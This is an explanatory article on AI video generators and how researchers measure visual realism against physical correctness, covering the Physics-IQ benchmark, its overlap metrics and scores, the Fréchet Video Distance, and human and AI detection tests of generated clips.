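# Visual realism without physical correctness in generated video

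## What video generators do, and what counts as realistic or physically correct

A video generator is a model that produces video from text, a starting image, a starting clip or a mix of these. It computes every frame from patterns it learned in training from a very large collection of existing footage. A recent example is MAGI-2, which the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released on 24 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, it makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with speech and sound effects, and accepts up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips as reference material.

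Some interest in these models comes from outside entertainment. Robotics researchers, for instance, hope to use them as simulators in which a robot could try an action before performing it. For that purpose, a clip has to show what would really happen, but a generated clip can look like real footage even when a ball sinks through a table or a domino falls with nothing pushing it.

### From noise to footage

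Nearly all current text-to-video generators share a two-part design. Developers first train an autoencoder, then train a transformer to work with the autoencoder's output. *SQuad* (2026), a paper on making such models run more efficiently, summarizes this design.

The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns the latent back into a video. According to *FrameForge* (2026), the encoder in HunyuanVideo 1.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Tencent, shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each and the number of frames by a factor of about 4, and keeps 32 numbers for each remaining position. This reduces a five-second clip of 121 frames at 848 by 480 pixels from about 148 million colour values to about 1.6 million numbers.

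Developers judge the autoencoder mainly by how closely the restored video matches the original. They often add a penalty when a second network can tell the restored video from real video. Both criteria concern faithful compression. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) stresses that the autoencoder's training does not take actions or control into account.

The transformer, a type of network that language models also use, generates the latent. During training, developers blend the latent of a real clip with random noise, adding anything from a trace to enough to hide almost all of the clip. The transformer receives the blend and a caption, and estimates the direction from the noise to the clean latent. The training procedure then adjusts the transformer to reduce its average error over all the numbers in the latent. After training, the transformer can start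 from noise alone and remove some of it at each step, guided by the user's text, until a clean latent is left for the decoder to turn into frames. Researchers call this sort of generator a diffusion model, and they call the version that estimates a direction flow matching. Each new sample of starting noise produces a different video, so one request can yield many clips.

*NEWTON* (2026), a paper on planning for physically grounded video, points out that one caption is consistent with many physically distinct trajectories. A starting image narrows the possibilities. In the usual method, which *SCOPE* (2026) describes for a simulator of shooting games, the latent of the given image replaces the noise at the first position in time, and training counts errors only at later positions. A starting clip narrows the possibilities further because it also shows how fast things are moving, whereas a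 photograph of a ball on a floor does not show whether the ball is rolling.

Most diffusion generators process the entire clip at once, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains, so the label "next-frame prediction", which people often apply to all video generators, is loose. Other systems, including CausVid, the subject of that article, do produce their frames in order. Developers don't build either kind with a component that computes forces, or a list of objects with their masses and speeds. If a ball in a generated clip falls at the right rate, it does so because training made that outcome likely. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly states that current generators capture statistical regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as objects generally falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

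### One ball, one row of dominoes

Suppose a clip shows a ball rolling steadily toward a row of dominoes, and an obstacle in the middle of the row is too heavy for a domino to move. The clip ends just before the ball arrives, and a video generator has to generate the next five seconds. In reality, the ball would knock over the nearest domino, the dominoes would topple one after another up to the obstacle, and those beyond it would stay standing.

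Here are some continuations that a generator might produce:

- *The shimmering clip.* Textures crawl, edges flicker and the light has the flat look of an old video game. But the ball strikes on time, the near half of the row goes down and the far half stands. It looks fake and it is correct.
- *The ghost-push clip.* Every frame could be a photograph. The fall carries on past the obstacle, though nothing touches the dominoes there. It looks filmed and it is impossible.
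- *The short-roll clip.* The picture is just as good, and the ball loses speed and comes to rest a few centimetres from the row. Balls do that. This ball, at the speed the opening clip showed, would not have.

A generated video is visually realistic if it is hard to tell from filmed footage by its looks alone. The ghost-push and short-roll clips meet this standard, but the shimmering clip does not. Commercial models now do well by it, at least over short stretches. Runway, which sells one, found in its own study that over 90% of participants could not reliably distinguish clips made by its Gen-4.5 model from real footage. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026) mentions that the participants judged five-second videos one at a time, which is probably an easier test for the model than a side-by-side comparison.

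A video is physically plausible when a viewer can notice no violation of physical law in the events it depicts. *SemComp-Bench* (2026), which tests whether generated videos complete a task, checks for objects that change direction without a cause, solid bodies that pass through each other, and reactions that begin before contact. The ghost-push clip fails such a check, and the short-roll clip passes. *Physion-Eval* (2026) separates plausibility from the detection of fakes, noting that a synthetic video can be physically sound and a real one can show implausible motion after someone has manipulated it.

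Generated videos can have sharp individual frames but physically implausible dynamics, a fault that Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) list as typical in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, which introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments. They gave Runway Gen 3, an older model, a scene in which a burning match is lowered into a glass of water. In the generated video, a candle appeared from nowhere as soon as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. Each frame was of high quality, even though the sequence was physically impossible.

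Plausibility is a lenient standard. On the five-point scale in *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), a plausible static scene can score highly, and missing actions are graded separately, under instruction following. This separation is sensible for grading, but it means that a generator can score well on physics by avoiding any difficult motion.

A generated video is physically correct if the events it depicts are the ones that would happen from the given start, within natural variation. Some variation has to be allowed because nobody can stage the same domino run twice and get identical frames. The shimmering clip is the only one above that is correct. A tester can't establish this without knowing how the real event turned out, so Motamed and colleagues filmed real events for their test.

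The starting conditions must also determine the outcome, or there is no single right answer to compare with. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of the benchmark, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) liken a good prompt to an exam question. A person with the prompt and the starting frame should be able to predict the result with high confidence, but the prompt should not give the answer away. One of the original prompts described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe toward a rubber duck, with no hint of the ball's speed. In HunyuanVideo 1.5's video, the ball stopped. That is an error when compared with the filmed take, but it is hard to call it one given the information the model had.

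Pairs of scenes show the difference between plausible and correct most clearly. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) use pairs of almost identical images, such as a box resting a few millimetres before or past the point where it would tip off a table. The box should stay on the table in the first case and fall in the second. A generator that shows it staying in both may have made two plausible videos, but one of them is wrong. A judge who rates each video alone can't catch this error. The generators that Luo and colleagues tested gave the same outcome for both images in most of the pairs.

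Physical understanding, unlike the other three, is a property of the model, and no single clip shows it. A model has it if it has learned something about how things move and interact that is general enough to apply correctly to situations unlike those in its training footage. Researchers can only infer this, and a long run of correct continuations in unfamiliar scenes is good evidence for it. Wrong continuations are evidence against it, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a model might have the relevant information and still fail to show it in the video.

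Published work does not consistently distinguish "realistic" from "physically correct". *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, has a visual plausibility score that covers both appearance and common-sense physics, so a model could in principle score higher just by rendering better textures. The term "physical realism" is even less clear, because *Physion-Eval* uses it to mean plausibility to a viewer, while Motamed and colleagues use it to mean agreement with a filmed outcome.

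### World model or pixel predictor

Researchers disagree about how much a convincing video reveals about the model that made it. According to Motamed and colleagues, some think video generators are learning world models and discovering the laws of physics, while others think they are sophisticated pixel predictors that reproduce the look of reality without understanding its principles. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses "world model" to mean a learned system whose internal representations capture reusable structure in an environment and so support prediction, imagination or planning.

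The argument for world models starts from the training task. To predict how a video continues, a model needs to capture how objects move, that things fall down, and that juice poured into a glass of water changes the water's colour. A model that captured none of this would keep making errors, and training reduces errors. In their 2025 preprint, Motamed and colleagues describe proponents as saying that prediction is impossible without such understanding. In the published version, they soften this to "hard", which is much easier to defend.

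Proponents also compare video generators to language models, which have acquired impressive text understanding from the equally simple task of predicting the next word or word fragment. Motamed and colleagues themselves add that language models learn syntax and grammar from text prediction alone. Another analogy is with the brain. According to a line of thought that runs from Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century to the modern theory of predictive coding, the brain builds its picture of the world by constantly predicting its sensory input. Supporters can also point to the videos themselves. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), a survey, credits current generators with respecting gravity, handling collisions and keeping track of hidden objects, although nobody taught them physics explicitly.

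Sceptics answer that watching is passive. A child with a toy can push it, see what follows, and push it differently. A model in training only receives recordings, so it cannot observe what its own intervention would have changed. Motamed and colleagues call its task of telling correlation from causation nearly impossible. Sceptics also object that the model learns from the digital world, not the physical one that a robot or an animal lives in. Finally, they argue that a model may be able to make a video look real just by reproducing common patterns from its training data, which researchers call shortcuts. For example, when Motamed and colleagues gave Lumiere, a Google model, a clip of a red pool table, the table turned green as soon as the generated part began, presumably because most pool tables on film are green.

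None of these arguments is decisive. The language analogy shows that a simple objective can teach a model deep structure, but leaves open whether training on video has done so. The analogy is also loose, because most diffusion generators do not predict frames in order. The objection from passivity is weakened by the many people in footage who push, drop and pour things, since the training data then includes interventions, even if the model never chooses them. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that prediction alone could lead to much better understanding, but they leave open whether larger models will be enough or training will have to become interactive. The survey *World Models* treats the same issue as perhaps the most consequential open question in the field.

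Ordinary scenes cannot show whether a video generator has learned physics or only imitates familiar footage, because both camps expect a good generator to handle them. If nothing blocks a row of dominoes, a model that has learned why dominoes fall and a model that has only absorbed many domino videos will both show the whole row falling. An obstacle halfway along the row can distinguish the two models, because mechanics requires the fall to stop there, while familiar footage would suggest that it continues to the end. Motamed and colleagues chose several of their experiments with this distinction in mind, and used a rubber duck as the obstacle in their domino scene.

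## Measuring physical correctness against filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ by filming 66 small experiments. They gave each video generator the beginning of a recording, had it generate the rest, and compared the result with the real footage.

The experiments cover solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. A basketball falls into a plastic crate, a knife cuts through half a tangerine, a paper towel drops onto a dish of blue liquid, and a teapot turns on a rotating platform. Some scenes have contrasting versions. A row of dominoes runs once unobstructed and once with a rubber duck in its path, and a pillow receives a kettlebell in one scene and a piece of paper in another. A generator that has learned only that pillows sink when something lands on them would wrongly show the pillow sinking under the paper.

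### From recording to test item

Three fixed cameras filmed each of the 66 experiments from the left, centre and right at 30 frames per second. The team then repeated each experiment under conditions as close to identical as they could manage, which brought the total to 396 eight-second videos. The 198 videos from the first takes are the test items, and the second takes show how much the results vary when the same experiment is repeated.

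The first three seconds of a test item are the conditioning, which a generator may see, and the remaining five are the filmed outcome it has to predict. The two parts meet at the switch frame, which the researchers chose by hand for each scene. This frame has to contain enough information to determine what happens next without showing it. In the domino scene, the first domino has begun to tip at the switch frame but has not yet touched the second.

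Generators differ in the input they accept. A video-to-video model gets as much of the three-second clip as it accepts, while an image-to-video model gets only the switch frame. Models that accept text also get a written description of the scene, which is meant not to reveal the outcome. The testers convert the footage to the frame rate and picture size that suit each model, so that video format doesn't lower its score.

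Most earlier tests of physical prediction used computer-rendered scenes. With simulation, a researcher can produce thousands of variations and know the exact position and speed of every object. But commercial generators learned mostly from natural footage. If one of them fails on rendered blocks, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to predict the mechanics or whether the unfamiliar look caused the failure. Filming real experiments removes that doubt, but it yields a small set of scenes and no record of forces or masses, so researchers can compare only pixels.

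To compare the generated videos with the filmed ones, Motamed and colleagues decided against using a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images, because such models were not yet sensitive enough to violations of physics. They also found the usual measures of video quality unsuitable. Some compare pixels or perceived similarity, and another, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the overall statistics of two collections of videos. A generator can do well on any of these measures even if its videos show a ball bouncing the wrong way.

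Because the cameras were fixed, a change in a pixel almost always came from a change in the scene, which made a simpler measurement possible.

### Motion masks

A motion mask is a black-and-white video in which white marks the pixels that changed. To make one, a program converts each frame to greyscale and blurs it slightly to reduce noise. It averages the first few frames to get the background, an image of the scene at rest. For each new frame, it shifts the background slightly toward that frame, subtracts one from the other, and turns a pixel white if the difference exceeds a threshold. It then removes stray specks and fills small holes. The program processes the filmed and generated continuations in the same way, so the tester can overlay the two masks.

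The method is deliberately crude. Motamed and colleagues claim no novelty for it and regard the footage as their main contribution. A mask does not show what moved, so a ball, its shadow and a passing hand all appear white. Because the background keeps adapting, an object that comes to rest eventually fades from the mask, and the spot it left stays white for a moment. A change in colour without a change in brightness does not appear in the mask.

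### Four measures of agreement

Three of the four measures in Physics-IQ apply intersection over union (IoU) to the masks. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap.

Spatial IoU measures *where* something happens. The program stacks all the frames of a mask into one map, in which a pixel is white if it was white at any time. If R is the white region of the real map and G that of the generated one, then

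Spatial IoU = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

In the ghost-push clip, where the dominoes keep falling beyond an obstacle halfway along the row, G would be about twice as large as R, so the clip would score only about 0.5 even if everything else were perfect. The measure doesn't depend on timing or direction, so a ball that rolls from right to left along the correct track gets the same score as one that rolls from left to right.

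Spatiotemporal IoU measures *where and when*. Here the program compares the masks frame by frame and averages over the T frames:

Spatiotemporal IoU = (1/T) × Σₜ |Rₜ ∩ Gₜ| / |Rₜ ∪ Gₜ|

This measure penalizes small, fast objects heavily. Once two shapes no longer overlap, the distance between them doesn't affect the score, so a ball that arrives a tenth of a second late can score as badly as one that arrives three seconds late.

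Weighted spatial IoU measures *where and how much*. Instead of stacking the frames, the program calculates for each pixel i the share of frames in which it was white, rᵢ in the real mask and gᵢ in the generated one:

Weighted spatial IoU = Σᵢ min(rᵢ, gᵢ) / Σᵢ max(rᵢ, gᵢ)

A pendulum crosses the same spot repeatedly, while a rolling ball crosses it once, so their weighted maps would differ even if their stacked maps looked alike. Neither map reflects the order of events.

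The fourth measure, mean squared error (MSE), leaves the masks aside and compares the pictures themselves. With n pixels per frame and brightness values from 0 to 1,

MSE = (1/n) × Σᵢ (real pixelᵢ − generated pixelᵢ)²

averaged over all frames. Lower is better. MSE covers faults that the masks can miss, such as an object that changes colour. It is a poor detector of small events. A ball that fills half a percent of the picture could vanish entirely and raise the MSE by 0.005 at most, and brightening the whole picture by 7% of the brightness range would cost about the same.

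A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. The picture is a black grid of four by four squares. A white ball enters from above and falls down one column at one square per frame, through squares A, B and C to D at the bottom, where it stays. In the generated video, the ball does the same one frame late. For simplicity, the mask marks only the square the ball has just entered.

| Frame | Real motion | Generated motion | Squares in common | Squares in either |
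|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | none | D | 0 | 1 |

Both stacked maps contain A, B, C and D, so the spatial IoU is 4/4 = 1. The weighted spatial IoU is also 0.8/0.8 = 1, because each of these squares is white in one frame out of five in both masks. The spatiotemporal IoU is 0, because the masks never share a square at the same moment. For the MSE, one square differs in the first frame, two in each of the next three, and none in the last, where both balls lie in D. That is 7 wrong squares out of 80, or about 0.09. In a picture of 100 by 100 squares, the same mistake would give 0.00014.

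If the generated ball fell on time but shook in square D during the fifth frame, the spatial IoU would still be 1, but the other two IoU measures would each fall to 0.8.

A delay of one frame matters in real footage of falling objects. A tennis ball is about 7 centimetres wide. After a drop of 20 centimetres, it moves at about 2 metres per second and covers its own width in roughly a thirtieth of a second, which is one frame. The same delay would make very little difference for liquid spreading slowly across a dish.

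### Physical variance and the final score

Two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly, because friction differs slightly or a hand lets go a moment later, and chaotic motion amplifies these differences. Motamed and colleagues call the difference between two takes the physical variance. They measured it by scoring the second take as if a generator had produced it. On average, the second takes reached a spatial IoU of 0.678, a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535 and a weighted spatial IoU of 0.577, with an MSE of 0.002. Without a correction for physical variance, real footage would therefore lose almost half of the possible score on spatiotemporal IoU, which tests timing.

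The score therefore takes the second takes as its ceiling. Rädsch and colleagues write the formula out in full. In simplified notation, with S, ST and W for the three IoU averages of the generator and a star for the values of the second takes, it is

Physics-IQ score = 100 × [ ⅓ × (S/S\* + ST/ST\* + W/W\*) − (MSE − MSE\*) ]

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut off. A generator that agreed with the first takes as closely as the second takes do would have three fractions equal to 1 and nothing to subtract, and would score 100. The ceiling is an average over all the scenes, so it allows for natural variation in the benchmark as a whole rather than in each experiment separately.

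The formula gives the MSE very little weight. A generator whose MSE is 0.010, five times the value for real video, loses 0.8 points for it. In practice the score is close to a plain average of the three overlap measures.

The score is not the percentage of scenes a generator gets right. A model could score 60 by handling most experiments perfectly and failing the rest, or by being somewhat off in all of them. Freezing the scene doesn't raise this score, as it can with plausibility ratings, because when something moves in the real footage, a still video has no overlap to count.

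Rädsch and colleagues illustrate the formula in a footnote with what was then the highest score, 62.6. It comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, who had Sand.ai's MAGI-1, the predecessor of MAGI-2, generate 16 candidates for each scene and used a second model to guide the process and choose among them. Their averages, as percentages, were 43.9 for spatial IoU, 33.9 for spatiotemporal IoU and 32.5 for weighted spatial IoU, and the footnote gives ceilings of 66.4, 53.2 and 56.9. The calculation runs as follows:

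- Location: 43.9 / 66.4 = 0.661
- Location and timing: 33.9 / 53.2 = 0.637
- Location and amount: 32.5 / 56.9 = 0.571
- Average of the three: 0.623, or 62.3 points
- Subtraction for MSE: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points
- Score: 62.0

This matches the 62.0 in Yuan and colleagues' table. The slightly higher figure, 62.64, is the same method's official result in a Physics-IQ challenge at the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV. The footnote mistakenly repeats 33.9 instead of giving 32.5, and its printed numbers add up to 62.8. The method lost most on the amount of motion, where it reached 57% of the ceiling, compared with 66% for location.

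### The first results

Motamed and colleagues first tested six generators that companies had released or announced in 2023 and 2024. They tested two of them, Google's VideoPoet and Lumiere, twice, once with several frames as input ("multiframe") and once with a single image.

| Model and input | Score | Spatial IoU | Spatiotemporal IoU | Weighted spatial IoU | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | 100.0 | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.002 |
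| VideoPoet, multiframe | 29.5 | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.137 | 0.010 |
| Lumiere, multiframe | 23.0 | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Runway Gen 3, image | 22.8 | 0.201 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| VideoPoet, image | 20.3 | 0.141 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.012 |
| Lumiere, image | 19.0 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, image | 14.8 | 0.132 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| Pika 1.0, image | 13.0 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.078 | 0.014 |
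| Sora, image | 10.0 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.030 |

The rounded averages in this table do not always reproduce the published score. For VideoPoet with several frames, the formula gives about 27 instead of 29.5. One possible reason is that the ceiling changes with the frame rate and picture size at which the testers compare the two takes. The ceilings in the worked example above are also slightly lower than those in this table.

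The best model scored less than a third of the ceiling. VideoPoet and Lumiere, the two models tested with both a single frame and several, scored 9.2 and 4 points higher with several. This is expected, since the extra frames show how fast objects are moving.

Some image-based models were particularly weak on timing. Pika and Sora each reached about a fifth of the ceiling for location, but less than a tenth for location and timing together. Oddly, Lumiere with a single image had the lowest spatial IoU of all but the highest spatiotemporal IoU. This can happen because a burst of false motion stays in the stacked map permanently but affects the frame-by-frame measure only in the frames where it occurs.

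Sora ranked last, but Motamed and colleagues expected a version that obeyed the prompt's instruction to keep the camera static to score substantially higher. They found Sora's videos often visually and artistically superior, but the videos frequently cut to another shot. A cut changes nearly every pixel, so nearly the whole mask turns white. If the real motion covers a tenth of the picture, the spatial IoU then cannot rise much above 0.1, however accurate the physics is. Motamed and colleagues accept that the benchmark severely penalizes cuts, camera movement and invented objects, and argue that a test should err on the side of caution in a field prone to hype. That choice is defensible, but it means that a low score does not by itself show that a model gets the physics wrong.

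Some generated continuations were convincing, including VideoPoet's of a rotating brush smearing paint across glass and Runway Gen 3's of red liquid pouring over a rubber duck. VideoPoet failed on the scene with the basketball falling into a crate, and Runway on the one with the knife and the tangerine. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) remark in *Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?*, the first version of the study, that fluid scenes tended to work better than solid mechanics. The measures may explain part of this difference. A spreading liquid covers a broad area, and two broad areas overlap easily even if the details differ, while a falling ball leaves a narrow track that a generated ball can miss altogether.

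Motamed and colleagues checked whether the scores agree with what people see, using 25 randomly chosen scenes. They blurred all the videos slightly so that differences in sharpness would matter less. In one study, participants saw a real clip next to a generated one and picked the more physically plausible of the two. They chose Runway's video over the real one in 2 of 25 trials and VideoPoet's image-based video in 1 of 25, and never chose a video from the other six entries.

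In a second study, the participants compared generators with each other. They preferred Runway to Stable Video Diffusion by 22 to 3, VideoPoet with several frames to Sora by 19 to 6, and Lumiere with several frames to Pika by 16 to 9, all in line with the scores. Only the pair closest in rank went against the scores: Lumiere's image-based version beat VideoPoet's by 15 to 10 despite scoring 1.3 points lower. Only the first two results are clear, since coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 nearly a quarter of the time. The study supports using the score to tell good models from bad ones, but provides little evidence about differences of a few points. It also tested whether the scores agree with people's judgments of plausibility rather than correctness.

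### The highest score now

The highest score on the original benchmark is now 64.5. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) reached it in *GEOPHYS* with the large version of MAGI-1, given the three-second opening clip. They too generated 16 candidates per scene. Without using the filmed outcome, they picked the candidate whose frames changed most regularly, as measured by networks trained on still images.

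The lead over 62.6 is small compared with the differences between laboratories. Without any selection, MAGI-1 scored 50.0 in the tests by Internò and colleagues and 55.2 in those by Yuan and colleagues. Internò and colleagues made a better comparison by applying the earlier selection method to the same 16 videos per scene that they had used for their own. The earlier method scored 62.3, about two points less than their own method.

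They also calculated that a perfect selector, which knew the filmed outcome and always picked the best-scoring of the 16 candidates for each scene, would reach 72.9. That would still leave MAGI-1 27 points short of a second real take. Better selection can therefore close only part of the gap, and closing the rest would require generating videos that score higher.

The record also depends heavily on the opening clip. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, MAGI-1 scored 55.2 with the clip and 29.8 with only the switch frame. OpenAI's Sora 2, with selection among 16 candidates, had the best image-based result in their comparison, at 46.4. Without selection it scored 42.3, more than four times the first Sora's 10.0. That improvement is less certain than these scores suggest, because Rädsch and colleagues got only 12.7 from Sora 2 with the original prompts in April 2026, and found that the service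 performed notably worse than in October 2025.

Newer papers increasingly report Physics-IQ Verified, the revised benchmark that Rädsch and colleagues built after their audit. It uses rewritten prompts, cleaned reference footage and a different formula, so its scores can't be compared with those from the original benchmark. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 for its own image-based model, the highest of 17 in a comparison based on the standings of 16 September 2026. *Get the Next Moment Right* (November 2026) also uses the revised version to test continuations from images and clips. As researchers switch to the revised version, the record of 64.5 on the original may stand simply because fewer of them are trying to beat it.

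## Measuring visual realism, and the missing correlation with physics

Physics-IQ scores measure how far generated events depart from filmed ones. Testing whether visual realism and physical correctness are correlated also requires measuring the realism of the same videos. Motamed and colleagues used an AI judge to measure realism and found no significant correlation between its verdicts and the physics scores. How much that result means depends on how well the judge measured realism and how much can be inferred from eight data points.

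### Detection tests and preference votes

In a forced-choice test, a viewer sees a real clip and a generated one and has to pick out the generated one. Guessing gives 50%, so if viewers are right only half the time, they can't tell the generator's clips from real ones. Psychologists like this design because viewers who suspect every clip still have to choose one, so their suspicion doesn't raise their score.

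In a single-clip test, the viewer labels one video at a time as real or generated, which is closer to what people do online. The share of fakes caught depends heavily on how suspicious viewers are, since someone who calls every clip generated catches every fake. That share therefore has to be compared with the share of real clips wrongly called generated. If the two are equal, viewers can't tell real clips from generated ones, even if both shares are far from 50%.

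A public leaderboard instead measures preference, by showing visitors two videos generated from the same prompt and having them choose the one they like better. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of D points predicts that the higher-rated model will win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of its contests. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether people and software can detect generated videos of public speakers, lists the August 2026 ratings of seven generators. SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest, 1,221, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 the lowest, 1,016, so Grok should win about 76% of the votes between them.

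Voters in these comparisons don't see real video, and they may prefer a clip because it follows the prompt better or has more attractive lighting. In Shykula and colleagues' detection test, people recognized Grok's clips as fake 76.5% of the time, more often than those of any other generator. They recognized the clips HunyuanVideo generated from text only 42.7% of the time. Part of this mismatch may come from the subject, because the test clips showed only people speaking. Even so, a high leaderboard rank is poor evidence that people will mistake a model's videos for real footage.

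### Fréchet Video Distance

Researchers who want a number without recruiting viewers often calculate the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. A program feeds every video to I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions, and records the network's output as a list of numbers called features. It summarizes the real collection by the average of these lists, μᵣ, and by their covariance, Σᵣ, a table of how much the features vary separately and together. After doing the same for the generated collection, it calculates

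FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

where the subscript 9 marks the generated collection and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and zero means that the two collections have the same average and the same spread. A single clip has no FVD.

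Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, showed that the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is more sensitive to the content of frames than to motion. They made two distorted versions of real videos by warping or blurring them. In one, they applied the same distortion to every frame. In the other, they applied a new distortion of the same strength to each frame, which made the picture wobble. The individual frames were equally bad in both versions, and a standard distance for still images differed by about 1% at most. But the wobble, which people notice easily, raised the FVD by only 3.6% on a set of face videos and by 14% to 36% on five other sets.

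They also tried removing motion altogether. They had several older generators produce 16,384 videos each, replaced every video with its first frame repeated 16 times, and selected 2,048 of these frozen videos to make the FVD as low as possible. For DIGAN, a generator trained on time-lapse footage of skies, the selected frozen videos had an FVD of 116, which was better than the 157 for its ordinary moving videos.

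Ge and colleagues attribute the bias to I3D's training on action recognition, where a network can identify "playing saxophone" just by detecting a saxophone. When they instead used features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, the distance responded much more strongly to the wobble, and selecting among frozen videos lowered it by at most 13%.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) finds the bias in a generator's output as well as in damaged footage. It splits the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, and identifies the ten directions that respond most to a change in appearance and the ten that respond most to flicker. For videos from ModelScope, an older text-to-video model, the appearance directions accounted for 29% of the I3D-based distance and the flicker directions for 15%. With VideoMAE-v2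 features, each group accounted for a little under 10%. Most of the distance lies outside both groups, so these shares show a tendency of the measure but don't fully describe what it responds to.

Better features make the FVD more sensitive to flicker, but not to physical errors such as a ball that rolls smoothly but stops too early. The FVD therefore can't measure physical correctness with either kind of features, and with I3D features it mostly measures how good the frames look.

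### Whether viewers can still tell

Recent detection tests show that people miss a large share of current generated clips. Shykula and colleagues showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognized 52.6% of the generated clips, which the researchers describe as near chance. But they called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could partly tell the two groups apart. Under the usual model of signal detection, these two figures correspond to about 71% correct answers in a forced-choice test. When LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, continued the first frame of a real video, the volunteers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, nearly the same rate as for real clips.

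In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested whether 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production could tell generated clips from real ones. The clips were silent, lasted 8 to 12 seconds, and showed film scenes, historical footage or nature. Viewers identified 43% of the clips from Google's Veo 3 as generated, but also called 36% of the real clips generated. They were especially suspicious of nature clips, accepting fewer than half of the real ones as real. The set contained only six Veo clips, each the best of several attempts, so the result shows what a careful user can achieve rather than what the model usually produces.

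The largest of these tests concerns wars, disasters and other crises. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, had nine generators continue the first frames of real videos, and 20 reviewers judged about 16,000 of the results. The reviewers could also answer "uncertain". Their success depended heavily on the generator, as it did for Shykula's volunteers:

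| Test | Generator | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 | 43% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | LTX 2.3, from an image | 25.2% | 24.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 24.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 22.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | Kling | 45.1% | 22.8% |
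| Liang and colleagues | OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 22.8% |

How well people detect generated video probably also depends on what happens in the clip. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used close-ups of cutting, brushing and squeezing, a genre that people watch for its soothing sounds. Ten annotators judged 87.5% of the clips correctly on average, and 81% in the set with Veo 3.1 Fast, the hardest generator for them. In one clip from Sora 2, a tomato kept its shape after a knife had sliced it. That kind of mistake can't occur in a five-second clip of somebody talking to a camera. The tests also differ in other ways, since these annotators could hear any sound and some of them were researchers in video generation. Still, if people use physical mistakes to spot fakes, a detection test partly measures physical plausibility as well as appearance.

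The best AI judge that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was correct about 71% of the time, well behind the annotators. Some judges also relied on watermarks, which have nothing to do with realism. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 96% of Sora 2's image-based clips as generated when they carried Sora's watermark, but only 25% after the researchers removed it. The judges also labeled too many clips "real", and did better when they compared a real clip with a generated one.

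Liang and colleagues found that a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated clips with a lot of movement as more strongly fake than nearly static ones, by 5.5 to 8.4 points depending on how they asked. The comparison controls for generator and source video. A generator could therefore look more realistic to such a judge by showing less movement, but the missing motion would lower its Physics-IQ score.

### Gemini's verdict on the Physics-IQ videos

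For their own test of realism, Motamed and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the real and generated videos of each scene in random order. They wrote the prompt in the voice of a video collection's owner who had mixed up camera footage with computer-generated clips and wanted help sorting them. The owner offered a $100 tip and asked Gemini to explain its reasoning before naming the generated video. Most of the published percentages are consistent with 198 pairs per video model, one for each test item.

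| Model and input | Frame size in pixels | Generated clip identified | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, image | 854 × 480 | 55.6% | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3, image | 1280 × 768 | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, multiframe | 128 × 224 | 77.3% | 29.5 |
| Lumiere, image | 128 × 128 | 79.8% | 19.0 |
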